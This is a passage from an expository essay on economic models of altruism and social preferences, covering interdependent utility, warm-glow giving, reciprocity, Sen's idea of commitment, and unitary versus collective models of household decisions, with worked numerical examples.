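One person can also care about another through a third. If Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's utility and Ben puts 0.5 on Carol's, then Ann's utility is V1 = v1 + 0.5·v2 + 0.25·v3, and she would give something up for Carol even if they had never met. Here Ben's feelings do affect Ann's choices, because if he stopped caring about Carol, Ann would too.

### A couple at dinner and a group of volunteers

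Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, developed this approach for decision analysts, who help people make choices that fit their own preferences. They call concern for another person's own value "specific altruism" and concern for that person's overall value "general altruism". They aim to convert general altruism into specific altruism, so that an analyst can compute everyone's ranking from people's own values alone.

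They make each person's weights add up to one. If w1 and w2 are the weights that Ann and Ben put on their own value, then

V1 = w1·v1 + (1 − w1)·V2
V2 = w2·v2 + (1 − w2)·V1,

and the solution for Ann is

V1 = [w1·v1 + (1 − w1)·w2·v2] / [1 − (1 − w1)(1 − w2)].

Suppose Ann and Ben each put a weight of 0.8 on their own value and 0.2 on the other's overall value. The denominator is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so Ann's weight on her own value is 0.8/0.96, or 5/6, and her weight on Ben's is 0.16/0.96, or 1/6. Her λ is therefore 0.2. If Ben were an egoist, it would be 0.25, for the same reason as in Jamison's game.

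In Simon and colleagues' main example, a couple choose a restaurant by its spice level, x, which runs from 0 to 1. The first person likes spice and has an own value of √x, but puts a weight of only 0.2 on it and 0.8 on the partner's overall value. The second has an own value of 1 − x and puts a weight of one half on each. Solving the two equations together gives the first person weights of 1/3 on their own value and 2/3 on the partner's own value, and the second person weights of 5/6 and 1/6. The couple would want spice levels of 1 and 0 if they were egoists, but with these weights they want about 0.06 and 0.01. Sympathy leaves some disagreement but narrows the range of reasonable compromises, much as it shortened Edgeworth's contract curve.

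Simon and colleagues show that this mutual feeling does not bring two people to the same ranking. If V1 and V2 were equal for every outcome, v1 and v2 would have to be equal too, so the couple would need identical tastes to begin with. The simpler equations also show why the rankings differ. Ann weighs v1 against v2 in the ratio 1 to a, while Ben weighs them in the ratio b to 1. These ratios match only if ab = 1, and then the equations have no unique solution. In Simon and colleagues' version, this happens only if neither person puts any weight on their own value. Each then wants whatever the other wants, and the equations reduce to V1 = V2, which doesn't determine how good any restaurant is.

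So this kind of concern can't completely merge two agents into one. Ann's and Ben's rankings can come as close as they like to the identical rankings that λ = 1 would give them, but they can't become identical if the pair is coherent and their own values can vary independently.

The model requires Ann and Ben to agree about Ben's tastes, so that the v2 in Ann's formula is also Ben's own. Simon and colleagues call this condition midvalue consistency. If Ann thinks that going from hot to medium food improves Ben's dinner as much as going from medium to mild, Ben has to think so too.

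The equations don't have to be linear. In a variant of the dinner example, the second person's overall value is v2 multiplied by V1. Bland food leaves the spice lover with almost nothing, so the partner now gets almost nothing too, and the range of reasonable compromises moves up to between 0.13 and 0.25. For such cases Simon and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that the equations have a locally unique solution around a given one, provided that the effect of V2 on V1 multiplied by the effect of V1 on V2 is not exactly 1. This requirement is much weaker than coherence. The pair with a = b = 2 meets it, since the product is 4. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the gap and rely on the usual practice of using positive weights that add up to one, which keeps the product from exceeding 1.

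For larger groups, they suggest adding the group itself as an extra member. Each person then cares about their own value and the group's overall value, which depends in turn on the group's performance and each member's overall value. Their example is a campaign group of eight volunteers who all spend the same share x of their waking hours promoting an event. A volunteer's own value is 1 − x, and the group's performance is √x. Each volunteer gives a weight of 0.75 to their own value and 0.25 to the group's overall value. In the group's overall value, performance has a weight of 0.6 and each volunteer's overall value has a weight of 0.05. Solving the equations shows that volunteers weigh their free time against the group's performance at 5 to 1. They all prefer to spend 1 per cent of their waking hours on promotion, or a little over an hour a week, whereas egoists would spend none.

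Eight people who cared about one another individually would need 56 weights, one for each person's concern for each other person. The group version needs only 16, one for each member's concern for the group and one for the group's weight on each member. But members cannot have favourites, because each has to rank the other members' outcomes exactly as the group does. The model therefore does not suit a group in which two of the volunteers are married.

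### Does anything count twice?

The example of the dining couple comes from David Bell and Ralph Keeney, who argued in 2009 that only people's own values should enter an altruistic utility function. Otherwise, if Ann's enjoyment pleases Ben and his pleasure pleases her, her dinner counts once directly, again through Ben, and so on without end. Simon and colleagues take the objection seriously but reply that one can solve for all the utilities at once, much as John Nash solved directly for a game's equilibrium instead of following an endless series of best responses.

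This solves the problem of the endless series, but double counting can remain, depending on how the result is used. It doesn't affect Ann's choices, because the loop inflates the value of her dinner and Ben's by the same factor. It does affect sums of their utilities. When Ann keeps her 6 with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, her utility is 10 and Ben's is 5, so adding them gives 15 from a benefit worth 6. This is a reason for caution about social totals built from overall utilities.

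Bell and Keeney's restriction is also less limiting than it seems. The economist Paul Samuelson noticed that one could keep substituting utilities into utilities. According to Ray and Vohra, he saw no point in doing so, because if the process converges, everyone's utility is a function of the own values anyway. So we cannot tell from Ann's choices alone whether she cares about Ben's v or his V, since both versions can produce the same ranking.

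Simon and colleagues think people can judge a partner's overall satisfaction more naturally than the value the partner gets from one source. They suggest questions such as whether you would cut your weekend leisure from four hours to two if this raised your spouse's overall value from its lowest possible level to its highest. The question is odd because your spouse's overall value is supposed to include how your spouse feels about your lost hours.

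### Quarrels between people who love each other

Most disagreements between altruists are ordinary ones, in which each wants more. Ray and Vohra cite the Romeo and Juliet example in Bergstrom's 1989 paper "Love and Spaghetti, the Opportunity Cost of Virtue" to show that even universal love can leave people in conflict over a fixed amount of goods. Suppose the two share a plate of spaghetti, the value each gets from eating a portion is its square root, and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's overall utility. Each then wants 80 per cent of the plate, whereas without love each would want all of it.

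Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, identified a case in which two people disagree because each wants the other to have the better part. Suppose Ann and Ben each count the other's own value twice as heavily as their own, so that V1 = v1 + 2·v2 and V2 = v2 + 2·v1, and a benefit worth 10 will go to one of them. Ann's utility is 10 if she takes it and 20 if Ben does, while Ben's is 20 if Ann takes it and 10 if he does, so each would give it to the other. Bergstrom showed that if this case is ruled out, his model of a market with voluntary gifts between pairs of people has an equilibrium, meaning that there are prices at which everyone's purchases, sales and gifts are consistent with one another.

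The quarrel depends on each caring about the other's v. Suppose instead that Ann cares about Ben's overall utility, and that he would rather she had the benefit. Giving it to him would then lower both his overall utility and her own value, the only two things she cares about, so she keeps it. In terms of overall utility, the preferences in the previous paragraph become V1 = −3·v1 + 2·V2, which requires Ann to dislike benefits to herself.

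Simon and colleagues remark that very intense altruists with coherent preferences may all want less of a private good for themselves. The argument above shows that this cannot amount to Bergstrom's quarrel when two people each like their own share. So when two friends each insist on paying for dinner, it seems that each cares more about saving the other money than about the other's wishes, unless they enjoy paying.

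### Love, hate and efficiency

Knowing what people want does not settle whether mutual concern leads them to good outcomes. Ray and Vohra prove that in what they call a game of love and hate, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own action. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. The result is surprisingly strong because Nash equilibria need not be Pareto optimal in general, as prisoners' dilemmas show.

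The theorem holds whether people love each other, hate each other or do some of each. It requires that other people's actions affect a player only through those people's utilities. For example, Ben may care how happy Ann is, but her actions must not help or harm him in any other way. The system must also be coherent, and remain so when some players' utilities are held fixed. Finally, each person's utility must respond continuously to the others'.

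A linear example shows why this holds for people who love each other. Each person's own value depends only on that person's own action, and everyone's overall utility rises with everyone's own value. So everybody wants Ann to do what is best for Ann, and she does. Now suppose Ann and Ben hate each other, each putting a weight of −0.5 on the other's utility, and consider a plan in which both do something worse for themselves. Ann gains from the plan only if Ben gives up more than twice as much as she does, and Ben gains only if she gives up more than twice as much as he does. These conditions can't both hold, so no such plan benefits both of them.

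With stronger hatred the result fails. Bergstrom gave Ray and Vohra a story about Hatfield and McCoy, who both like whiskey and put a weight of −2 on each other's utility. This system is not coherent, and its solution is perverse in the same way as before, with each man's utility falling as he drinks more and rising as the other does. In equilibrium neither drinks, and both have a utility of 0. If each drank the maximum of 1 unit, both would have a utility of 1/3.

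Some economic situations meet the theorem's requirements. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, firms decide whether to adopt modern production methods, and each firm's profit raises national income and so demand for the other firms' goods. A prisoner's dilemma does not meet them, because a defector harms the other player directly. Ray and Vohra show that the game can still be written so that the players affect each other only through their utilities, but it then violates either coherence or continuity.

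Ann's original choice does not fit either, because passing the benefit on changes Ben's own value as well as his feelings about her. The same goes for anything people have to share, since what one person eats is gone for the other. Ray and Vohra note that benevolence can make even competitive markets inefficient. People may want someone else to get more than the market provides, and letting everyone make gifts does not always solve the problem.

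This also explains the contrast with Pearce (2008). *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans* shows that consistent plans, which later decision-makers will be willing to carry out when their turn comes, can be inefficient even though everyone cares about everyone else's overall utility. This result differs from Ray and Vohra's because, in a plan over time, whoever consumes first decides how much is left. Coherence does not explain the difference, since Ray and Vohra take much of their account of it from Pearce.

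To illustrate the problem, suppose three generations share 12 units of food. The first eats as much as it likes, the second does the same with what remains, and the third gets the rest. Each generation's own value is the logarithm of what it eats, and each puts a weight of one third on the overall utility of each of the others. These weights total two thirds, so the system is coherent. In its solution, each generation counts its own value twice as heavily as another's. The second generation therefore eats two thirds of what the first leaves. Expecting this, the first eats 6, which leaves 4 for the second and 2 for the third.

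All three would prefer a division of 5, 4 and 3. Each score below is the product of the three amounts, with the generation's own amount counted twice. The scores rank the divisions in the same order as that generation's overall utility.

| Generation | Score for 6, 4, 2 | Score for 5, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 288 | 300 |
| Second | 192 | 240 |
| Third | 96 | 180 |

The first generation cannot achieve this by eating 5, because the second would inherit 7 and eat about 4.7 of it, leaving 2.3 for the third. The first generation's score would then fall to 272. It would eat 5 only if the second could commit in advance to eating no more than 4.

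## Warm glow, reciprocity and commitment

Every utility function so far ranks outcomes by how well Ann and the people she cares about fare. If the benefit worth 10 reaches Ben, these functions assign the same value whether Ann or a stranger passed it on, whether Ben had been good to her, and whether she had made a promise, though people often care about such things. Economists have added inputs to the utility function to model the pleasure of giving, called warm glow, and the urge to repay kindness and unkindness, called reciprocity. Amartya Sen argued that a further motive, commitment, can lead people to act on goals that are not their own, but his critics doubt that this is possible.

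### The pleasure of giving

James Andreoni's *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) lets a donor's utility depend on what she keeps, x, on the total that a charity receives from everyone, G, and on her own gift, g:

V = U(x, G, g).

Her gift appears twice, both as part of G and on its own. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, so a dollar given by someone else is as good to her as a dollar she gives. A pure warm-glow giver cares only about x and g. Andreoni called the mixture of the two impure altruism.

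The slides *Why do people give?* show how to tell these donors apart. Suppose a foundation has already given $4 towards books for a child, and a donor with $46 wants the child to receive $15 in total. She gives $11. Now move $6 from her to the foundation's gift, so that the foundation gives $10 and she has $40. She gives $5. The child gets $15 and she keeps $35 in both cases, and her gift has fallen by exactly the $6 that moved. Economists call this complete crowding out. (If the extra $6 had come from someone else's pocket, a pure altruist would usually cut her gift by slightly less than $6, because she would in effect be richer and might want to spend some of the gain on the child.)

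A warm-glow giver who always gives away a third of her money would give $15.33 in the first case and $13.33 in the second. Her gift falls by only $2, and only because she has less money. For an impure altruist, take

V = ln x + 0.25·ln G + 0.25·ln g,

where ln is the natural logarithm, so that each further dollar of anything adds less than the one before. She would give about $14.20 and then $11.00, a fall of just over half the $6. If the foundation instead gave $28 in the first case and $34 in the second, her gift would fall by less than a third of the $6. The child would already have plenty of books, so warm glow would account for more of what she gave.

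Whether crowding out is complete matters for public policy. If all donors were pure altruists, taxing them to fund their favourite charity would not increase the charity's total income, as long as the government took no more from each donor than they already gave. Similarly, if the government borrows to cut taxes and the next generation must repay the debt, purely altruistic parents who plan to leave bequests save the tax cut and add it to what they leave their children. In Andreoni's model, neither donors nor parents fully offset the government's policy.

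Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, also found that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones increases total giving. The more altruistic person, who cares mainly about the total, donates nearly all of what she gains. The less altruistic person, who gives mainly for the warm glow, covers part of her loss by spending less on herself, so her donations fall by less than she loses. With pure altruists, the two changes would cancel out. Andreoni had earlier pointed out that the pure model also predicts that the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. That is hard to reconcile with the number of people who give to the Red Cross.

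### How complete is crowding out?

In a 1993 experiment, Andreoni put people in groups of three and let each contribute to a common fund. In one condition, he took 2 units from each person as a tax and put them in the fund. Voluntary contributions fell by only 1.43 units, or 71 per cent of the tax, so he concluded that people enjoy the act of contributing.

Gary Bolton and Elena Katok ran a similar test with a dictator game in 1998. In one condition, the dictator began with $18 and the recipient with $2, and in the other they began with $15 and $5. A dictator who cares only about the final division should pass $3 less in the second condition. The average amount passed fell by 86 cents, or 29 per cent of $3. This exaggerates the failure of pure altruism, because a dictator who would have passed less than $3 in the first condition can't pass $3 less in the second.

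Incomplete crowding out at one level of giving is also weak evidence about motives, because many different preferences can produce it. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) explain this in *Why Do People Give?*, and therefore measured crowding out at both a low and a high level of giving by others. People decided how much to give to a child, with pairs of budgets like the $46 and $40 in the example above. Crowding out fell as others gave more, as impure altruism predicts. However, a 2014 version of the paper reported that warm glow was weak and that altruism largely explained why people gave. This seems more convincing than the earlier results, because the experiment tested for the pattern that distinguishes the two motives and people had some reason to care about the recipient. It suggests that warm glow exists but may be a minor motive when the need is real.

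For Ann, warm glow can be added as an amount ω that she receives only if she is the one who gives:

V = v(Ann) + λ·v(Ben) + ω.

With λ = 0.2 and ω = 5, passing the benefit on is worth 2 + 5 = 7 to her, so she passes it on, just as she would with λ = 0.8 and no warm glow. If a coin toss instead decides whether she gets her 6 or Ben gets his 10, then with λ = 0.8 she hopes Ben wins, because 8 is more than 6. With λ = 0.2 she hopes to win, because without the glow of giving, his benefit is worth only 2 to her. The glow ω may include relief from guilt or social pressure as well as pleasure, and the coin toss doesn't help us tell these apart.

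### Kindness depends on what else someone could have done

Warm glow makes Ann's utility depend on what she does. In Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), her utility also depends on what she thinks of Ben's behaviour towards her. She wants to help him if he is trying to help her and to hurt him if he is trying to hurt her.

Rabin measured kindness by comparing what one player gives another with an "equitable" payoff. This is the midpoint between the most and the least that she could have given him, leaving out options that would have been worse for both of them. Her kindness is

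k = (what she gives him − the equitable payoff) / (the most she could give him − the least she could give him),

where the least now includes the wasteful options. In Ann's original choice, Ben could get 10 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 5. Her kindness is (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 if she passes the benefit on and −0.5 if she keeps it.

If k(Ann) is Ann's kindness to Ben and k(Ben) is how kind she believes he is being to her, her utility is

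V = her material payoff + k(Ben)·[1 + k(Ann)].

Being kind to Ben raises her utility when she thinks he is kind and lowers it when she thinks he is unkind. Her view of his kindness depends on what she thinks he expected. If he gives her an old painting that turns out to be valuable, the gift is only as kind as he thought it was when he gave it.

An ultimatum game shows how this can change the value of a division of money. Ben offers Ann 2 out of 10, and Ann believes he expected her to accept whatever he offered. If his only other option was to offer 5, the equitable payoff is 3.5, and his kindness is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −0.5. If his only other option was to offer nothing, the equitable payoff is 1, and his kindness is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5.

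Ann's kindness is −1 if she refuses and 0 if she accepts, because accepting is her only option that doesn't hurt them both. Suppose each unit of money is worth 0.2 in utility.

| Ben's other option | Ann's utility if she accepts 2 | Ann's utility if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 5 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Offer 0 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0 |

She refuses the offer when he could have split the money equally and accepts it when he could have kept everything. No function that takes only the two final payoffs as inputs can describe this, because in both cases she is choosing between 2 for herself with 8 for Ben and nothing for either. (Rabin's model is for games in which the players move simultaneously, so this calculation treats Ann's answer as a plan that she makes in advance. Later models deal with turns explicitly.)

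The size of the stakes also matters. If each unit were worth 1 instead of 0.2, accepting 2 would give her 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and she would accept it even though Ben could have offered 5. More generally, when stakes are large, Rabin's predictions are close to the ordinary ones.

Rabin calls an outcome a fairness equilibrium when each player maximizes this kind of utility and everyone's beliefs are correct. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 4X if they cooperate and X if they defect, while a lone defector gets 6X and the cooperator gets nothing. If each expects the other to cooperate, cooperating gives a utility of 4X + 0.5 × 1.5 and defecting gives 6X + 0.5 × 0.5, so they can sustain cooperation if X is no more than 0.25. Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the size of X, because each player believes the other is being unkind. The same two people may therefore be generous or hostile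 to each other depending on what they expect, and an observer who estimated λ from a single round could find it positive or negative.

### Experiments on intentions

Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested the idea in 2003 with a simplified ultimatum game. Proposers could offer 2 out of 10 or choose one alternative, which varied from game to game. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 per cent of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the alternative was to give the responder 8 and keep 2, 27 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was 18 per cent when proposers had no real alternative and 9 per cent when the alternative was to keep all 10.

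Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion predicts the same rejection rate in all four games, since any responder with an envy parameter α above one third would rather both players get nothing than accept a division of 8 and 2. The difference between 44 and 9 per cent shows that responders also took account of what the proposer had turned down. But intentions cannot explain why some responders rejected 2 when the proposer had no choice, so those responders seem to have disliked the division itself.

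Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, studied rewards as well as punishment. Two players start with 12 points each. Player A can take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters triple whatever A gives. B can then send points back to A or spend points to destroy some of A's. In one version A chose the first move, while in the other a random device did. The possible payoffs were the same in both, but a random device has no intentions. The comparison is needed to distinguish reciprocity from inequality aversion, because an inequality-averse B who had been given points would also want to send some back.

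The study found that intentions affected both rewards and punishments. According to *Testing Theories of Fairness*, models that combine intentions with the distribution of payoffs fit the results, while models based on only one of them do not. Rabin's original formula is therefore incomplete because it includes only kindness, as are the functions in the earlier sections, which include only concern for final payoffs.

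### Sympathy and commitment

Reciprocity and warm glow add inputs to Ann's utility but still treat her as maximising it. Sen's *Rational Fools* questioned whether people always maximise their utility. According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, its argument depends on distinguishing between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen uses "sympathy" to mean concern for others that directly affects a person's own welfare, and "commitment" to mean choosing something that one believes will leave one worse off than an available alternative.

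The post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's example of how sympathy differs from commitment. You feel sympathy if hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, and you have a commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sen thought sympathy was in an important sense egoistic, because acting on it can improve your own welfare.

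Suppose seeing Ben get his 10 would raise Ann's welfare by 7. Passing the benefit on is then better for her than keeping her 6, so sympathy is enough to explain her choice. Now suppose it would raise her welfare by only 2, and she passes the benefit on because she thinks she ought to. She knowingly gives up 4 units of welfare, which is commitment. Her λ is above 0.6 in both cases, because λ describes her choice and not how she feels about the result.

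Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy objects that he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since the small one is what he got. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His annoyance makes sense if he would have chosen it out of commitment to good manners, because he still wanted the large one.

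Sen also allowed for a wider definition of commitment, in which a committed act can happen to be best for the person who does it, provided she would have done it even if it weren't. To tell whether Ann's act was committed, an observer would then have to know what she would do in circumstances that may never arise.

### Whose goals?

In *Goals, Commitment, and Identity* (1985), Sen separated three assumptions that economists often treat as one.

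*Self-centred welfare* means that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and other features of her own life, without sympathy or antipathy towards others. Ann violates it if Ben's benefit makes her happier. *Self-welfare goal* means that a person's only goal is to maximise her own welfare. Ann violates it if she wants Ben to have the benefit even if that reduces her welfare. *Self-goal choice* means that a person bases every choice entirely on pursuing her own goals, whatever they are.

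Someone can satisfy any of these conditions without satisfying the others. A sympathetic person who pursues only her own happiness violates self-centred welfare but satisfies self-welfare goal. Someone who devotes her life to a cause at the expense of her health may violate self-welfare goal but satisfy self-goal choice, because the cause is her own goal.

Violations of self-goal choice are harder to imagine. Suppose two doctors run clinics in different villages, and each wants only to cure as many of her own patients as possible. If they share their medicine, each cures 4. If only one hoards, she cures 6 and the other cures none. If both hoard, each cures 1. Neither doctor is selfish, but each serves her goal better by hoarding, whatever the other does. Sen thought that people in this position might follow a rule of cooperation because it suits them both, although neither has adopted the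 other's goal. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest. But he argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others.

The philosopher Philip Pettit accepted that commitment can change a person's goals but denied that it can make her act without pursuing goals of her own. On the ordinary understanding of action, someone who acts intentionally is trying to bring about something she wants, given what she believes. If the doctor shares her medicine deliberately, she must have some goal that sharing serves, such as treating the other doctor fairly. That goal is hers, even if she adopted it because of the other doctor's needs.

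Daniel Hausman reached a similar conclusion by starting from the concept of preference. He proposed that economists use "preference" to mean a ranking based on everything a person considers relevant to her choice, including duties and promises as well as expected benefits. Commitment then helps determine her preferences, so it cannot be set against them. Hausman still agreed with Sen that satisfying a person's preferences need not make her better off.

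Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, puts the objection as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside the person, acting on it does not express her agency. If it comes from inside, it is one of her own goals and so has not displaced them. Cudd replies that this relies on too narrow a theory of agency, and proposes a broader one that has room for Sen's view of commitment as a motive. Another reply is that the goal may belong to a group that includes the person.

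Sen replies that we should not infer a goal from every choice. Both doctors may act as if they cared most about sharing, yet later judge the year by how many of their own patients they cured. According to Peacock in *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, Sen stresses that cooperating players better satisfy their "true" preferences when they act on a moral rule. This claim makes sense only if the preferences they act on can differ from their true ones.

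One could ask the doctor how she would feel if a delivery error gave her the other clinic's medicine and she could not return it. If she would be pleased, she still ranks outcomes by how her own patients fare, and she shares because she follows a rule about how to act. If she would be sorry, she also cares about patients in the other village. She might make the same ordinary choices in either case.

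Sen's later example of an airline passenger seems to support a compromise. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines that you are enjoying the sun in a window seat when your neighbour asks you to lower the blind so that he can play a computer game. You think the game is silly, but you lower the blind. Pettit would be right that you have a goal, which is to accommodate a reasonable request. But you haven't adopted your neighbour's goal. If his game stopped working, you could have no wish to fix it, whereas someone who wanted him to play would try to help. A modeller can explain your action by your preferences, but only if they give weight to how you treat your neighbour, apart from how much he enjoys the game.

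### Can one function hold everything?

Whether a utility function can represent someone's choices depends on what goes into the function. Sen discussed a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl. She takes nothing when the bowl holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. If the only outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", her preference reverses between the two cases, so no single utility function can represent both choices. If the outcomes also include whether she took the last apple, one function can represent both, because she dislikes being rude more than she likes apples.

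The modeller can treat the other motives in this section the same way, by including in the description of Ann's choices whether she gave the benefit herself, what Ben could have done instead, what she believes he intended and whether she has made a promise. So Hausman and Pettit seem to be right that one function per person can represent everything that moves her, provided that her choices are consistent once described in enough detail. Sen also seems to be right that this function need not rank final outcomes as she would rank them if she had no part in bringing them about.

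If the modeller adds enough detail to give every choice its own description, no pattern of choices counts as inconsistent, and the function predicts nothing. A guest who took the last apple on Monday and refused it on Tuesday could be described as liking last apples better on Mondays. An extra input is useful only if it predicts choices the modeller has not yet seen, as the politeness rule does when it predicts that the guest will also leave the last pear.

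## Is a household one agent or several?

Economists often fit one utility function to a whole family, largely because of how governments collect data. A spending survey records that a household bought a kilo of meat and a pair of shoes, but seldom who ate the meat. The simplest way to analyse such records is to treat the purchases as the choices of a single decision-maker with one utility function and one budget. This is called the unitary model. It has implications that spending data can contradict, so economists have been able to test whether a household acts as one agent instead of assuming that it does.

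### How a family could have one utility function

Samuelson (1956), in *Social Indifference Curves*, gave the first of two well-known defences of the unitary model. Economists of the time liked to draw indifference curves for a whole country, as if it were one consumer. Samuelson proved that such curves do not exist in general, because what a country buys depends on how income is distributed among its people. The same problem arises for families, whose members also have different tastes. Samuelson therefore imagined a family whose members agree on a function that ranks combinations of their utilities, and who move income among themselves until no further transfer would raise this function. Such a family buys what a single consumer would buy, even if its members' tastes differ.

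The parable does not specify how the family comes to agree. *Samuelson's Dr. Jekyll and Mrs. Jekyll Problem* (2009) connects the agreed function with Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, when there are three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and meets a few mild conditions must let one member dictate the result.

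Gary Becker's 1974 defence of treating a family as one agent requires one member, the head, to care about the others enough to give them money, but it doesn't require the members to agree. The head's utility function then describes the whole family. By adjusting the gifts, the head produces the same division of spending that a dictator with the same preferences would impose, even though everyone else remains free to do as they like.

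### The Rotten Kid theorem

Becker concluded that if a caring head of a household gives money to all the other members, each of them will maximise the family's income, however selfish they are (Bergstrom 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*).

Suppose, for the moment, that Ben is Ann's father. He has an income of 90 and she has 30. She cares only about her own spending, while he maximises

V = ln x(Ben) + 0.5·ln x(Ann),

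where x is what each of them spends. Since his own spending has twice the weight of hers, he always wants her to have a third of the family's total. The total is 120, so he gives her 10 and she spends 40.

Ann again chooses between a benefit of 6 for herself and one of 10 for Ben, this time in money. Ben then decides on his gift.

| Ann's choice | Ann's income | Ben's income | Ben's gift | Ann spends |
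|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 6 | 36 | 90 | 6 | 42 |
| Pass on 10 | 30 | 100 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

Ann passes the benefit on even though her λ is zero. An observer who saw only this choice might take her for an altruist, but she wants the total to be larger because Ben, who is the altruist, will pay her a third of it.

This result depends on Ben giving after Ann chooses. If he had already handed over his 10 and would give nothing more, she would have 46 to spend if she kept the benefit and 40 if she passed it on, so she would keep it. Ben must also be rich enough, compared with Ann, to want to give. If Ann's income were 45 and Ben's were 75, he would think that she already had more than her third and would give her nothing either way, so she would again keep the 6.

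Even when the head gives last and gives generously, the theorem can fail. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, from 1989, Bergstrom showed by examples that it depends on an assumption called transferable utility. The trouble starts when children care about what they do as well as what they spend. Suppose Ann, starting again from 30, can work extra hours and earn 12 more, which would raise the family's total to 132. The work is tiring, and she would need 15 per cent more money to be as well off as she is when rested, or 46 instead of 40. Ben takes her tiredness into account, so he now maximises

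V = ln x(Ben) + 0.5·ln(x(Ann)/1.15).

The 1.15 lowers V by the same amount whatever Ben gives her, so he still wants her to have a third, which is 44. She needs 46 to be willing to work, so she stays at home. This is inefficient, because if she worked and spent 47, Ben could spend 85 instead of 80 and both would be better off. But he can't credibly promise her 47, because once she has done the work, he prefers to leave her with 44.

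The result changes if her tiredness is equivalent to losing 6, however much she has. She still needs 46 to be as well off as before, but Ben now maximises ln x(Ben) + 0.5·ln(x(Ann) − 6). He first compensates her for the 6 and then gives her a third of the remaining 126. She ends up with 48, so she works.

The theorem holds in the second case because another unit of money is worth the same to Ann, tired or rested, as it is to Ben. Bergstrom's general condition is that each person's utility can take the form

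u(i) = A(a)·x(i) + B(i, a),

where a stands for everything the family members do. Their activities can make money more or less useful, but by the same factor A(a) for everybody. Each person can also like or dislike the activities in their own way, through B. The head can then move utility from one member to another at a fixed rate, as if it were money, and everyone gains from making the total as large as possible.

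Saving causes a further problem. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extended Becker's model to two periods and found that a parent's altruism can make the outcome inefficient. If Ben will give Ann enough to bring her up to a third of the family's money next year, each unit she saves today raises her spending next year by only a third of a unit, because he cuts his gift by the other two thirds. She therefore saves too little. This is the Samaritan's dilemma, in which someone known to help those in need gives others a reason to become needy.

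A household head who cares about the other members can make the family behave like one agent, but only for some kinds of choices and within some range of incomes.

### Two people and a weight

Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, from 1988, starts from two people with their own preferences. The only assumption it makes about how they settle their differences is that the result is efficient, or Pareto optimal, among the plans they can afford. With the usual assumptions about curvature, the household then maximises

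μ·u(A) + (1 − μ)·u(B),

where u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of Ann and Ben, who are a couple from here on, and μ is the weight that their decisions give to her. If μ never changes, this is a unitary model, since a sum with fixed weights is just another utility function. In the collective model μ can change with prices, with the couple's total income and with who brings the income in.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 a week between them and each one's utility is the logarithm of their own spending. Maximising the sum of their utilities, with weight μ on Ann's and 1 − μ on Ben's, gives Ann 100μ to spend. Let μ depend on s, the share of the income she receives, so that μ = 0.3 + 0.4s. If each receives 50, then μ is 0.5 and she spends 50. If 10 of Ben's pay goes to her instead, s rises to 0.6, μ rises to 0.54 and she spends 54. With μ fixed at 0.5, she would still have spent 50. The unitary model,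 in which μ is fixed, therefore implies income pooling, meaning that a household's purchases depend on its total income and not on who receives it.

Becker's family pools its income too, as long as the head is giving. When father Ben was giving Ann 10, a tax that moved 5 from him to her would have made him cut his gift to 5, and nothing else would have changed. A tax that moved 20 would have left her with 50 to spend instead of 40, because he could not have cut his gift below zero.

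The models also differ in what they imply about prices. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly and the household receives just enough money to go on affording what it bought before. The resulting change in its coffee purchases, per unit of price, is a compensated price effect. For good i and the price of good j, it is

S(i, j) = ∂q(i)/∂p(j) + q(j)·∂q(i)/∂x,

where q is the quantity bought, p the price and x the household's total spending. Economists arrange these effects in a table called the Slutsky matrix. If the household has one utility function, the matrix is symmetric, so the effect of the tea price on coffee equals the effect of the coffee price on tea. Both are second derivatives of the same function, the least money needed to reach a given utility, and it makes no difference which price one differentiates by first.

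In the collective model, a price can also affect purchases by changing μ. Writing out both routes gives

S(i, j) = (the effect with μ held fixed) + (∂q(i)/∂μ)·(∂μ/∂p(j) + q(j)·∂μ/∂x).

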